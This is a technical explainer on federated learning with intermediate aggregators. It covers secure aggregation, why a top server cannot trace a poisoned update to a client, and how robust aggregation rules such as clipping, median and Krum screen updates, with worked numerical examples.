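# Detecting malicious updates at intermediate aggregators in hierarchical federated learning

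## Background: federated learning with aggregators in between

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data from many owners without requiring them to share that data. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends out only the resulting change to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. A server merges these changes into one shared model. Hierarchical federated learning puts intermediate aggregators, often computers at mobile base stations, between the owners and that server. Each aggregator merges the changes from its own group of owners and passes a single result upward. This saves time and network traffic, but it also makes changes meant to damage the model harder to detect at the server, which receives only merged changes. An intermediate aggregator is the last machine to handle each owner's change separately, so it is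 the obvious place to look for malicious ones.

### One round

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term "federated learning" and its standard procedure in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Tavallaie, Thilakarathna and colleagues (2024) write in *SHFL* that the procedure's averaging step is the only combining rule in large-scale use, and give Apple and Google as examples.

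The participants, or clients, were phones in the original work; elsewhere a client may be a hospital or a bank. At the start of a round the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model. Each client runs several steps of gradient descent on its own data, and each step nudges the parameters in a direction that lowers the model's error on that data. The client then returns its update, which is either the changed model or the difference between the changed model and the one it started from. (The two are interchangeable, because the server knows the starting point.) The server averages the changed models, giving more weight to clients with more data:

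$$w = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the model from client $k$, $n_k$ is the number of training examples held by that client, and $n$ is the total over all clients in the round. The average becomes the new global model, and the next round begins.

Clients take several training steps before sending anything because uploads are slow. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to upload at 1 MB/s or less, so sending updates limits training more than computing them does. They trained a next-word predictor on ten million social-media posts, grouped by author into more than 500,000 clients, with 200 clients in each round. The model needed 820 rounds to reach 10.5% accuracy when each client sent a single gradient per round, but only 35 when clients trained locally before sending an update.

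### Adding the intermediate aggregators

*Client-Edge-Cloud Hierarchical Federated Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the layout that most later work builds on. Its intermediate aggregators are edge servers, each with its own clients, and its top server is in the cloud. Each client trains for $\kappa_1$ steps and sends its model to its aggregator, which averages the models in its group and sends the result back to the same clients for further training. After $\kappa_2$ of these group averages, the aggregators send their models to the top server, which averages them into a new global model. All clients then continue training from this model. The top server therefore receives models once every $\kappa_1\kappa_2$ local steps, or every 60 steps when $\kappa_1=6$ and $\kappa_2=10$.

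Deeper trees work the same way. In *Security Assessment of Hierarchical Federated Deep Learning*, Alqattan, Sun and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 clients under 20 edge servers, with two group rounds for each of 20 global rounds. They also ran a version with a middle layer of four servers, in which the lowest aggregators ran 120 rounds in total.

Federated learning systems use intermediate aggregators partly because large networks are already hierarchical. In *Hierarchical Federated Learning for Networked AI*, Azimi-Abarghouyi, Bennis and Tassiulas (2026) note that gateways, access points, edge servers and regional controllers sit between devices and data centres in any large deployment, and argue that the learning system should have as many levels as the network has levels of coordination. Another reason is scale. Tavallaie and colleagues note that a single cloud server becomes a bottleneck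 when many clients send at once. In *EdgeFaaS* (2026), a framework for running hierarchical federated learning workflows, each client communicates only with its cluster's aggregator, which the framework places on the node with the lowest average network delay to the cluster's clients.

Liu and colleagues simulated 50 clients and five edge servers, with a cloud link ten times slower than the edge link, and measured how long training took to reach 85% accuracy in recognising handwritten digits. It took 385.9 seconds with averaging only in the cloud, every 60 steps, and 97.7 seconds with averaging at the edge every six steps and in the cloud every 60. The size of the gain depends on the assumed tenfold difference in delay. Training time fell steadily as edge averaging became more frequent, but energy use on the devices fell from 29.4 to 10.1 joules and then rose to 19, when the extra transmissions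 used more energy than they saved.

### Averaging twice gives the same answer as averaging once

Both levels use the weighted average. An aggregator weights each client by its share of the group's examples, and the top server weights each group by its share of all examples. Suppose that clients A and B report to one aggregator and client C to another, and that the model has a single parameter:

| Client | Examples | Parameter after training | Aggregator |
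|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 300 | 8 | 1 |
| C | 600 | 3 | 2 |

Averaging in one step gives (100×4 + 300×8 + 600×3) / 1,000 = 4.6. In two steps, aggregator 1 computes (100×4 + 300×8) / 400 = 7 and sends the top server 7 and its count of 400. Aggregator 2 sends 3 and its count of 600. The top server computes (400×7 + 600×3) / 1,000, which is also 4.6. The results match because the group's count cancels. A has weight 100/400 within its group and the group has weight 400/1,000, so A's overall weight is 100/1,000, the same as in one step. If the aggregators left out the counts, the top server would take the plain average of 7 and 3 and get 5.

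The arithmetic of the additional layer therefore neither dilutes nor magnifies a poisoned update. However, the equality covers only a single aggregation step. When $\kappa_2$ is greater than one, clients restart from their group's average several times before the top server aggregates, so the models they finally contribute have followed a different training path than they would have under a single server.

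### Why honest updates differ

Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every example is drawn independently from the same distribution. Clients' data are almost never IID, since a phone holds what its one user types and photographs. McMahan and colleagues created an extreme non-IID case by sorting a standard collection of handwritten digit images by digit, cutting it into 200 blocks and giving each of 100 clients two blocks, so that most clients had examples of only two digits.

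A client that holds only threes and sevens has no data to keep the model accurate on the other eight digits. Gradient descent on that data moves the parameters towards telling threes from sevens, while training on another client's data moves the same parameters towards telling zeros from fours. Both clients are honest and started from the same model, but their updates point in different directions, and more local steps widen the gap. This slows training. With the same local training settings, McMahan and colleagues needed 20 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on shuffled data and 229 on sorted data.

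In a hierarchy, disagreement can occur at either level, and Liu and colleagues measure the two separately, as the distance between a client's gradient and its group's and the distance between the group's gradient and the global one. In one of their arrangements, each client has examples of a single digit and each aggregator has ten clients, one for each digit. The groups are then nearly identical, but the clients within each group have no digits in common. An aggregator that treated disagreement as a sign of malice would raise many false alarms in such a group. Dropping the one client with sevens would also remove everything the group could contribute about sevens.

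### Poisoned updates

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies poisoning attacks by what the attacker controls. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training examples, while in model poisoning, the attacker controls the model's parameters directly, which in federated learning means sending a malicious update. A client with poisoned data may follow the training procedure exactly, so its update is a correct computation on bad inputs. A client that poisons the model can send arbitrary values. In both cases, the aggregator receives an update but cannot see how it was produced.

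Attacks can be classified by aim as well as by method. An untargeted attack, which NIST files under availability poisoning, lowers the model's overall accuracy. A backdoor attack trains the model to give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains a particular pattern, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, without changing its behaviour on ordinary inputs. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader term "targeted attack" for any poisoning that harms performance on one task but not on the others.

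How easily a defender can detect an attack depends on the attack's aim. NIST considers availability poisoning usually detectable because accuracy falls sharply. Tavallaie and colleagues warn, however, that an untargeted attack may go unnoticed for a long time, which seems right when the drop in accuracy is small and non-IID data already make accuracy fluctuate. A backdoor doesn't cause such a drop, so a model that contains one can pass an accuracy check on normal inputs.

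Hierarchy also affects how vulnerable federated learning is to attack. Alqattan and colleagues point out that every additional node is another place to break in, and that an edge server can itself become malicious. In their simulations, the hierarchical models withstood untargeted attacks well, which they attribute to the repeated averaging. That may be part of the reason, but the hierarchical models also went through two to six times as many rounds of averaging at the lowest level as the flat model, and so had more training in which to recover. Backdoor attacks were more successful against the hierarchical models, especially when the malicious clients were in areas covered by two edge servers.

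A robust aggregation rule, such as the median or Krum, replaces the weighted average to limit the influence of a minority of malicious updates. Most such rules need an honest majority because they rely on agreement among updates, and honest updates become the outliers when malicious clients outnumber honest ones.

### Secure aggregation

A client's update can reveal some of its private data, even though the data itself stays on the device. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) give the example of a phone keyboard that predicts the next word. Common models for this task have at least one parameter per vocabulary word that changes only if the user typed that word, so anyone who reads the update can tell which of these words the user typed.

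Images can leak as well. If only one example in the client's batch activates a neuron in the model's first layer, the gradient for that neuron's weights is the example multiplied by some number $c$, and the gradient for its bias is $c$, so dividing the first by the second returns the example exactly. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, subtract each recovered example from the gradient, which isolates further examples, and repeat. In this way, an observer who only reads the gradients of an honestly trained network recovered 94–100% of image batches of up to 128. The attack requires a fully connected first layer of a common type (ReLU) and a client that sends a single gradient instead of the result of several training steps.

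Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, find less risk from a different method, in which the attacker searches for an image whose gradient matches the observed one. They judge reconstruction improbable, even from a single image, against modern image models and with a server that follows the rules. The two results are compatible because Valadi and colleagues exclude attacks that compute the data directly. Even an uncertain risk can stop a project, though. They describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model on heart-failure readmissions. The pilot ended without an extension after the privacy regulator found that the local models might expose patient data.

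Secure aggregation answers this by letting the server compute the sum of the updates without reading any of them. In the version by Bonawitz and colleagues, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, the mask. One of the two adds it to its value and the other subtracts it. All arithmetic is modulo some fixed number larger than any possible sum. With 100 as that number, and with masks of 40 between clients 1 and 2, 75 between 1 and 3, and 62 between 2 and 3, the exchange looks like this:

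| Client | Private value | Masks | Number sent (modulo 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +40 +75 | 20 |
| 2 | 8 | −40 +62 | 30 |
| 3 | 3 | −75 −62 | 66 |
| Sum | 16 | 0 | 116, that is 16 |

The server obtains the correct total of 16. It cannot infer client 1's private value from the 20 alone, because with other masks any private value from 0 to 99 could have produced it. Real updates are long lists of fractions, which the clients round to integers and then mask entry by entry. For a weighted average, each client multiplies its update by its number of examples before masking, and the server divides the sum by the total number of examples.

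When a phone drops out, the masks it shares with other clients no longer cancel. If client 3 vanishes after the others have sent their numbers, the server gets 20 + 30 = 50, but the true sum is 13. Bonawitz and colleagues have each client split the secrets behind its masks into shares and distribute them to the other clients, so that enough remaining clients can rebuild the missing masks. Each client also adds a private mask, which protects its update if it was only late. The protocol tolerates the loss of up to a third of the clients, and with 1,024 clients and about a million parameters it raises traffic 1.73-fold. According to *LightSecAgg* (2021), rebuilding masks remains the main obstacle to large groups. *DisAgg* (2026) describes a later variant that reduces the load by having each client share masks with only a few neighbours.

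An intermediate aggregator can run the same protocol within its group, and it then receives only the group total. The masks hide poisoned updates as well as honest ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) observe in *SAFELearning* that most methods for detecting malicious updates need to inspect each one, and they show that a single attacker could backdoor the global model under the Bonawitz protocol.

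## Why the top server cannot name the client

When a hierarchical system produces a damaged global model, its operators face three obstacles in tracing the damage to a client from the top server. The server has no client data to check an update against. It receives sums of updates rather than individual updates. And if the groups use secure aggregation, individual updates stay hidden even from the aggregators that sum them, so the operators cannot retrieve them from lower in the tree.

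The top server's lack of client data would be a problem even if it received every update separately. An update that pushes the model towards strange answers may come from an attacker or from an honest client with strange data, and the two updates can be identical.

Defences usually get round this by assuming some trusted point of comparison. *EnCAgg* (2026), a screening method for a server without client data, assumes that the server has a list of at least two clients known to be honest, and it compares the other updates with theirs. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) mentions a hardware solution. Intel's OpenFL system can run a client's training in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that keeps its contents secret and can prove which program it is running. The server can then check the program before it accepts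 the update, but it cannot check the data this way, so data poisoning remains possible.

### Many sets of updates give the same sum

Better hardware or a cleverer test cannot recover what addition has removed. Let the $n$ clients in a group send updates $u_1, \dots, u_n$, and let $S$ be their sum. Pick any two clients $i$ and $j$ and any vector $v$. Suppose that client $i$ had sent $u_i + v$ and client $j$ had sent $u_j - v$, while everyone else sent the same as before. The new sum is

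$$(u_i + v) + (u_j - v) + \sum_{k \neq i,j} u_k = S$$

The server receives $S$ in both cases, so any test it runs on $S$ gives the same result in both.

Now choose $v = u_j - u_i$. Client $i$ then sends exactly what client $j$ sent before, and the other way round. If $u_j$ was the poisoned update, there are two possible histories, one in which $j$ is guilty and one in which $i$ is, and both lead to the same $S$. A procedure that accuses $j$ in the first history also accuses $j$ in the second, where $j$ is innocent. Client $i$ could be anyone else in the group, so the sum is compatible with $n$ different culprits. (For a weighted average, let $u_k$ stand for client $k$'s update multiplied by its number of examples, and the sum again stays the same.)

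A limit on the size of updates does not remove the ambiguity. *VeilFL* (2026) builds on a check that enforces such a limit on each update without revealing the update. The limit rules out many choices of $v$, but if both original updates are within it, they are still within it after the two clients swap updates.

The argument covers only a single sum and assumes that the operators know nothing else about the clients. If they knew that client $i$ had no data that could produce $u_j$, they would have a reason to suspect $j$. Several sums over different sets of clients can also reveal more than a single sum does. *Armadillo* (2025) cites work in which a server inferred client data from sums over many training rounds, which is possible when the system chooses each round's participants carelessly. Some tracing methods place clients in overlapping groups so that the defender can use this leak.

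If $i$ and $j$ belong to different groups, the swap changes one group's total by $+v$ and the other's by $-v$. A top server that receives the totals separately can therefore distinguish the two histories. This is the information about location that a hierarchy preserves, and it is lost once a node adds the two totals.

Secure aggregation deliberately uses the same arithmetic, with a random mask in place of $v$. In the keyboard example of Bonawitz and colleagues, the server can learn that at least one user typed a certain word, but not which user. Similarly, in a poisoning attack, an intermediate aggregator that runs the protocol can learn that its group's total moved a parameter too far, but not which client moved it.

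### What averaging does to one bad update

Suppose ten clients each send a change to a single parameter. Nine honest clients send 1 and a malicious one sends 21. The average is (9×1 + 21) / 10 = 3. Averaging cuts the malicious client's excess from 20 to 2, but the parameter still moves three times as far as it should. Ten clients each sending 3 would produce the same average, as would eight sending 1 and two sending 11.

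Honest updates vary, so a detector has to compare the excess with the ordinary variation. If honest changes still average 1 but vary independently with a standard deviation of 2, the average of $m$ honest changes has a standard deviation of $2/\sqrt{m}$, while the excess from one poisoned update falls to $20/m$. As $m$ grows, the excess shrinks faster than the standard deviation. The table shows this for the update of 21 at each level of a tree with ten clients per aggregator, five aggregators per regional server and five regional servers under the top server.

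| Result | Clients included | Expected value | Excess | Standard deviation of an honest result | Excess divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The client's own update | 1 | 21 | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Aggregator's average | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0.63 | 3.2 |
| Regional average | 50 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| Global average | 250 | 1.08 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.6 |

An intermediate aggregator that receives separate updates would easily detect the malicious one, which is ten standard deviations from the honest average. A node that compares the 25 group averages would probably detect the bad group. At the regional level, the remaining deviation looks like ordinary variation, so a top server that receives only the five regional averages has little evidence of the attack.

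Real updates have many parameters, so a detector can combine evidence from all of them. However, the calculation assumes that honest updates vary independently. With non-IID data, whole groups can differ, for example because one base station serves a hospital and another a school. Averaging within a group does not reduce this variation, so an honest group can look more unusual than a contaminated one.

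### Noticing damage, locating the branch, naming the client

Noticing damage and naming the client that caused it require different information. To notice damage, the operators only have to test the combined model. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), the server sends the model to selected clients, which measure its error on their own data and report it. The server uses these errors to estimate the model's overall quality and adjust the reputations of the clients that took part in the previous round. It then chooses clients with high reputations for the next round. The method works with secure aggregation because it never uses an individual client's update.

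However, operators can learn from a bad result only that something went wrong in the previous round, and a backdoor may not affect the result at all. They cannot tell from the sum which participant to blame, and reputations become informative only as clients take part in more rounds alongside different participants.

The top server needs a separate total from each group to locate the branch that sent a malicious update. If one total is far from the others, the operators can leave it out or look more closely at that group. The total may also differ because an honest group has unusual data or because the aggregator altered it.

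To name the client, the operators need its separate update and an identity that lasts beyond one round. Some systems deliberately provide no such identity. In those that *VeilFL* considers, clients submit anonymously and nobody can link one submission to another. If the service rejects five submissions, its operators cannot tell whether five clients made one mistake each or one client came back five times with the same credential. Revealing a client's identity after its first rejected submission would distinguish these cases, but *VeilFL* warns that this may be too harsh, because a client can exceed the size limit by accident.

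### Google's 2019 design

All these obstacles occur together in Google's production system for training models on Android phones. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner et al., 2019) describes the system when it served about ten million active devices a day, with a few hundred in a typical round. A program called the master aggregator manages the rounds of each training task and starts one or more aggregators to share the work. All of these programs run in Google's data centres rather than at base stations, but the aggregators have the same place in the tree as edge servers.

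The design needed this layer partly because the server's computation for secure aggregation grew with the square of the number of users, which limited a group to hundreds of devices. Splitting a round into groups reduces the computation. If one group of 1,000 devices takes 1,000² = 1,000,000 units, ten groups of 100 take 10 × 100² = 100,000. Each aggregator therefore ran the protocol on its own devices, with a minimum group size, $k$, that the engineers set for each task. The master aggregator then added the resulting intermediate sums without secure aggregation.

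When secure aggregation was switched on (it was optional), the master aggregator received a separate sum for each group of at least $k$ devices. It could in principle have compared these sums to find an unusual group, but it could not have identified a device that way. Google's aggregators were short-lived programs, so a group did not correspond to a lasting part of the network, such as the phones around one base station.

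The top server can train the model from sums alone, because the weighted average requires nothing else, but many defences need more information. For example, a server that receives only the sum 12 cannot compute the median, because the values could be 1, 2 and 9, with a median of 2, or 3, 4 and 5, with a median of 4.

Other parts of the design protected privacy but also removed evidence. The aggregators kept updates in memory and wrote nothing to permanent storage until the master aggregator had combined the whole round. As a result, neither an intruder in the data centre nor a later investigator would have found a log of each device's updates.

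Devices also took part anonymously. Google used an Android service to check that the device and the app were genuine, rather than checking who the user was. Bonawitz and colleagues expected this to give some protection against poisoning by compromised devices. They did not address people using many genuine phones to steer a model, which this check cannot catch.

Before releasing a model, Google compared it with an alternative in live use, which would show if it was worse. Users saw no predictions from models still in training. But the comparison came after training, which is late to start looking for the client that caused the damage. The next-word model for Google's keyboard, Gboard, trained for 3,000 rounds over five days on sentences from 1.5 million users. If it had failed the comparison, any of those users' phones could have been responsible.

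*Project Florida* (Madrigal Diaz, Manoel and colleagues, 2023) describes a Microsoft system built on the same pattern. The system divides clients into "virtual groups", runs secure aggregation in each, and passes the results to a master aggregator. The customer supplies the code that combines these results, for example as a Python script. A defender could use that code to compare groups but not individual clients, because it receives only each group's aggregate.

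Google's practice has changed since 2019. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes an improved protocol that can aggregate updates from thousands of clients per round, which Google used for Gboard's language models. Larger groups are better for privacy, but they dilute a poisoned update further and increase the number of clients that could have sent it.

In 2026 Daly and colleagues described a new production system for Gboard. Phones now upload encrypted training data, and a program in trusted execution environments on Google's servers does the training. The system publishes the program in a public log and ties each upload to it. Google's operators can see which uploads each round uses but cannot read them. This partly removes the first obstacle, since the program has the data and could check each contribution before using it. But the published program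 would have to include the check, and the system's privacy rules would probably prevent it from naming a culprit.

### Whether averaging in tiers is protection enough

Identifying the malicious client matters only if poisoning still does harm after several layers of averaging. The 2024 simulations by Alqattan and colleagues test this most directly. They compared a flat system with the two trees described earlier, which have three and four levels, counting the clients as one level. They made 1, 5 or 10 of the 100 clients malicious, and in separate runs compromised some of the 20 edge servers instead.

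Untargeted attacks did little harm to the trees. When ten clients trained on randomly changed labels, the error rate on handwritten digits rose by about 0.2 percentage points. The flat system resisted the attack slightly better than the trees did, so the tiers do not explain the resistance. Alqattan and colleagues attribute it to only a few clients taking part in each round, but in their set-up the participants stayed the same throughout. A simpler explanation is that nine clients in ten had correct labels.

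An attack in which ten clients reversed the signs of their parameters clearly damaged the flat model but barely affected the tree-structured ones. This result supports averaging in tiers, though the trees' extra rounds may have helped.

The corresponding result for compromised servers is harder to interpret. The study reports that the error rate on the two simpler image collections rose by at most 0.4 points even when ten servers reversed the signs. If ten of the 20 servers had done so, their contributions would have roughly cancelled those of the honest half, and the model could hardly have learned anything. *Security of Distributed and Federated Deep Learning Systems* (Alqattan, 2025), a thesis that repeats the experiments, shows the compromised servers as a percentage in its charts. Ten per cent would be two servers, which fits the result much better.

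Backdoors, by contrast, succeeded more often in the trees than in the flat system, and most often in the four-level tree. Their success also grew with the number of malicious clients, while the error rate on clean images hardly changed.

Backdoors worked best in areas covered by two edge servers, where a client can connect to both. If both servers count its update, the client gets more than its normal weight. With 100 clients of equal size, its weight almost doubles, from 1/100 to 2/101. The study does not isolate this effect, but double counting would help explain why backdoors worked best in these areas. This suggests that aggregators should check whether a client also reports to a neighbour.

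It is less clear that depth itself favours backdoors, because the trees' extra rounds also gave malicious clients more chances to train the backdoor. Alqattan writes that frequent aggregation amplifies targeted attacks. A fair test would give all three systems the same amount of local training.

The study used plain averaging without screening at every node, and its models were small neural networks that sorted small images into ten classes. It is good evidence that tiers of plain averaging do not stop backdoors, but it can't show how a tree with screening would perform or how large the effect would be for a language model.

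The top server has one defence that does not require identifying the malicious client. Before the server sent out the global model, Alqattan and colleagues applied Neural Cleanse, which looks for neurons a backdoor may have affected and repairs the model. This greatly reduced the backdoors' success in all the systems. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, object that the method works only for image classifiers with a limited number of classes, and only when the backdoor responds to a pattern of pixels. The Newcastle experiments used image classifiers with ten classes, so they do not resolve this objection. Repairing the model also leaves the malicious client in the system, where it can send another poisoned update in the next round.

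### How extra levels hide the traces

In a follow-up on detection, *Analysis of deep learning under adversarial attacks in hierarchical federated learning* (2025), Alqattan, Snasel and colleagues measured how much the edge servers' models differed from one another and asked whether those differences could separate contaminated servers from clean ones. They counted a server as malicious if it was compromised itself or had compromised clients, so even a perfect detector of this kind would identify only the affected branch, not the client responsible.

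The score combines four measures: the angle between two models' parameter vectors, the distance between them, their correlation, and how far two distributions diverge. It uses several measures because an attacker can make an update look normal on one while it remains unusual on another. Each measure is scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the score is the square root of the average of their squares, which gives large differences more weight.

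Alqattan's thesis contains an earlier version of the study with the full results. The simulation had 20 edge servers in four regions, and half were malicious. In the regional attack, all the servers in two regions were malicious and the other two regions were clean. In the distributed attack, the four regions had five, three, two and zero malicious servers. After the first global round, a standard clustering method divided the servers into two clusters by score. The table shows how well separated the clusters were on a scale from −1 to 1, where values near 1 mean the clusters were compact and far apart. Each range covers three image collections and, in the attack columns, four kinds of attack.

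| Tree | No attack | Regional attack | Distributed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three levels | 0.36–0.55 | 0.77–0.93 | 0.73–0.94 |
| Four levels | 0.57–0.60 | 0.72–0.93 | 0.56–0.74 |

The method produces two clusters even when no server is malicious, so the separation measured without an attack is the baseline. With three levels, both attacks raised the separation well above the baseline. With four levels, the regional attack still produced a clear separation, but under the distributed attack the separation was often no greater than the baseline, and some malicious servers were placed in the same cluster as honest ones.

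Regional averaging is the likely reason. In the four-level tree, the edge servers in a region restart from their shared regional average several times before the top server combines any models. The models of honest and malicious servers in the same region therefore become more alike, and the clusters begin to separate servers by region instead of by malice. This hinders detection when a region contains both honest and malicious servers, but not when the whole region is malicious.

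A simpler alarm, triggered by rising disagreement between servers, would also have failed. The average difference between servers was lower under attack than in clean training, so an operator relying on that alarm would have mistaken the attack for good progress. Alqattan explains that the malicious updates pulled in the same direction and so resembled one another.

In some ways these tests were easier for the detector than a real deployment would be. The attackers never changed their behaviour to avoid detection. The analysis compared the models of all 20 edge servers, whereas the top server of a four-level tree receives only four regional models. Half of the servers were malicious, so the attack left a strong trace, although it was impossible to tell from the clusters alone which one was honest because they were equal in size. A single malicious client in a group of five would leave a much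 fainter trace in its edge server's average, but the edge server would still receive that client's update before averaging it.

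## Screening updates by comparing them with one another

An intermediate aggregator that receives its clients' updates unmasked can compare them before averaging them. The comparison requires no data, but it assumes that honest updates resemble one another more than they resemble malicious ones. Much of the literature calls malicious clients "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing for a machine that may send anything, whether through malice or a fault.

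Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that averaging alone offers no protection. If the result is a fixed weighted sum of the updates, one client that knows the others' updates can produce any result it wants by sending an update that makes up the difference between their weighted sum and its target.

### The order of the checks

The aggregator first checks that an update has the right number of parameters and that every entry is a finite number, since a single invalid entry makes the corresponding entry of the average invalid. It should also distrust the number of training examples that a client reports, since a client can gain weight in the average by exaggerating it. *FLAME* (2021), a defence against backdoors, describes weighting by data size as insecure. Weighting clients equally or capping the reported number would limit the damage.

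Next comes size. The norm of an update is its length as a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. An attacker who wants one update to outweigh many honest ones has to make it long. Norm clipping shortens any update longer than a bound $M$ to exactly that length and leaves its direction alone:

$$u' = \frac{u}{\max(1, \lVert u \rVert / M)}$$

The aggregator could drop updates whose norm exceeds $M$ instead of clipping them. But an attacker who knows $M$ will keep every update just within that limit, and *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) points out that dropping and clipping are then equivalent.

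The bound $M$ is hard to choose because honest updates get shorter as training proceeds, so a bound that suits the first rounds is too loose later. *FLAME* adjusts its bound as the updates shrink. On wireless links, the bound must also allow for distortion and lost packets, according to the survey *Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning* (2023). The survey adds that clipping is less effective against backdoors that respond to a trigger pattern, because the pattern has little effect on the update's length.

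The aggregator measures how far each update lies from the others, or how much its direction differs, and then decides whether to drop it, weaken it or keep it. Tavallaie and colleagues distinguish filters that treat each parameter separately from filters that judge whole updates. The distinction matters for detection because a per-parameter filter can produce a sound average without identifying any client as malicious.

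### One group of ten

Suppose ten clients with equal amounts of data each send an update with two parameters. Clients A to G are honest and have similar data. Client H is also honest, but its data are unusual. Clients I and J are malicious. Client I aims to stop the training, while client J pulls both parameters down a little. The aggregator should ideally recover the average of the eight honest updates, which is (2.5, 2.5).

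| Client | Update | Length | Krum score | Cosine similarity to the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2.2 | 15 | 0.98 |
| B | (3, 1) | 3.2 | 14 | 0.94 |
| C | (2, 2) | 2.8 | 12 | 0.99 |
| D | (3, 2) | 3.6 | 8 | 1.00 |
| E | (4, 2) | 4.5 | 15 | 0.98 |
| F | (3, 3) | 4.2 | 15 | 0.99 |
| G | (4, 3) | 5.0 | 22 | 1.00 |
| H | (−1, 6) | 6.1 | 179 | 0.49 |
| I | (−21, −21) | 29.7 | 6,333 | −0.99 |
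| J | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 30 | 0.99 |

The plain average is (0, 0) because update I exactly cancels the other nine, which add up to (21, 21). Clipping at length 5 shortens I to (−3.5, −3.5) and H slightly, and the average becomes (1.76, 1.64). Update I still pulls the average in the wrong direction, but no more than an honest client's update could.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed two rules that work on one parameter at a time. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter. The first parameter's values, in order, are −21, −1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4, so its median is 2.5, halfway between the fifth and sixth values. The second parameter's median is 2. The result, (2.5, 2), does not have to match any client's update, and in this example it matches none.

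The trimmed mean removes a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Removing two at each end gives (2.33, 1.83). Even when all the attackers' values are at one end, trimming removes honest values from the other. In an example from the *ByzFL* software library (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), three honest clients send 1, 4 and 7 for a parameter and an attacker sends −4. Trimming one value at each end removes −4 and 7 and gives an average of 2.5, while the honest average is 4.

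Krum judges whole updates by distance. Blanchard and colleagues first considered choosing the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but found that two attackers can defeat this rule together. One sends an update far from the rest, which pulls the group's average towards it. The other sends an update at that shifted average, which the rule selects because the average is the point with the smallest total squared distance to the updates.

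Krum therefore ignores the remote updates. In a group of $n$ clients, and with protection against $f$ attackers, the score of an update is the sum of its squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, and the update with the lowest score becomes the result. The proof requires $2f+2<n$. With $n=10$ and $f=2$, each score covers six neighbours. D's are at squared distances of 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2, which gives 8, the lowest score in the group. Krum returns D's update and discards the other nine. (Some later papers count one neighbour more, which would not change the choice here.)

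Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. With $m=8$, it drops the updates from I and H, one an attacker and the other an honest client, but keeps the update from J, the second attacker.

Both rules compare every pair of updates. A server with 100 clients compares 4,950 pairs, while ten aggregators with ten clients each compare 45 pairs apiece, or 450 in total.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from 1 for the same direction, through 0 for a right angle, to −1 for opposite directions. In the table, each update is compared with the median. If the aggregator keeps only updates with a similarity above 0, it rejects only I. If it raises the threshold to 0.5, it also rejects H, which has a similarity of 0.49.

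Clustering groups similar updates. A common method, k-means, divides them into a number of clusters fixed in advance, usually two, and the aggregator keeps the larger. Here it excludes I. But if I doesn't take part in a round, k-means excludes H instead, and *EnCAgg* warns that the method may discard honest updates in any round without an attack. Density-based methods such as DBSCAN look for dense groups of updates and can return any number of clusters. They treat isolated updates as noise, which again puts H at a disadvantage, and a few attackers who send nearly identical updates can form a dense cluster that looks trustworthy.

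| Rule | Clients dropped | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | none | (0, 0) |
| Norm clipping at 5 | none | (1.76, 1.64) |
| Median | does not judge clients | (2.5, 2) |
| Trimmed mean, two at each end | does not judge clients | (2.33, 1.83) |
| Krum | all but D | (3, 2) |
| Multi-Krum, eight kept | H, I | (2.75, 1.88) |
| Cosine similarity above 0 | I | (2.33, 2.33) |
| k-means, two clusters | I | (2.33, 2.33) |

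Every rule handles I. Among the rules that screen clients, only Krum excludes J, and it also excludes nearly every other client. The two rules that exclude I but keep H produce the results closest to the honest average. This is partly luck, because a slightly higher cosine threshold would have excluded H too.

### What the proofs assume

The formal guarantees hold only under narrow conditions. Blanchard and colleagues assume IID data and honest updates close to the true gradient. For ten clients and two attackers, their formula requires the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient to be less than a sixth of the gradient's length. In the example, the honest updates lie about 2.1 from their average, which has a length of 3.5. The ratio is 0.6, so the theorem doesn't cover even this tidy group. The condition also gets harder to meet late in training, when the gradient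 shrinks but the variation between clients may not.

Practitioners had long preferred Multi-Krum to Krum, but it had no proof of robustness until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) supplied one in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. They divide the squared distance between a rule's result and the honest average by the variance of the honest updates, and judge the rule by the largest value this ratio can take. With ten clients and two attackers, they prove that the ratio is at most 4.4 for Multi-Krum and 7.8 for Krum, and no rule can guarantee less than 0.33. With a third attacker, Multi-Krum's bound rises to 7.8.

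Because the ratio is a multiple of the honest variance, the same guarantee permits twice the squared error when non-IID data double that variance.

### A majority in every group

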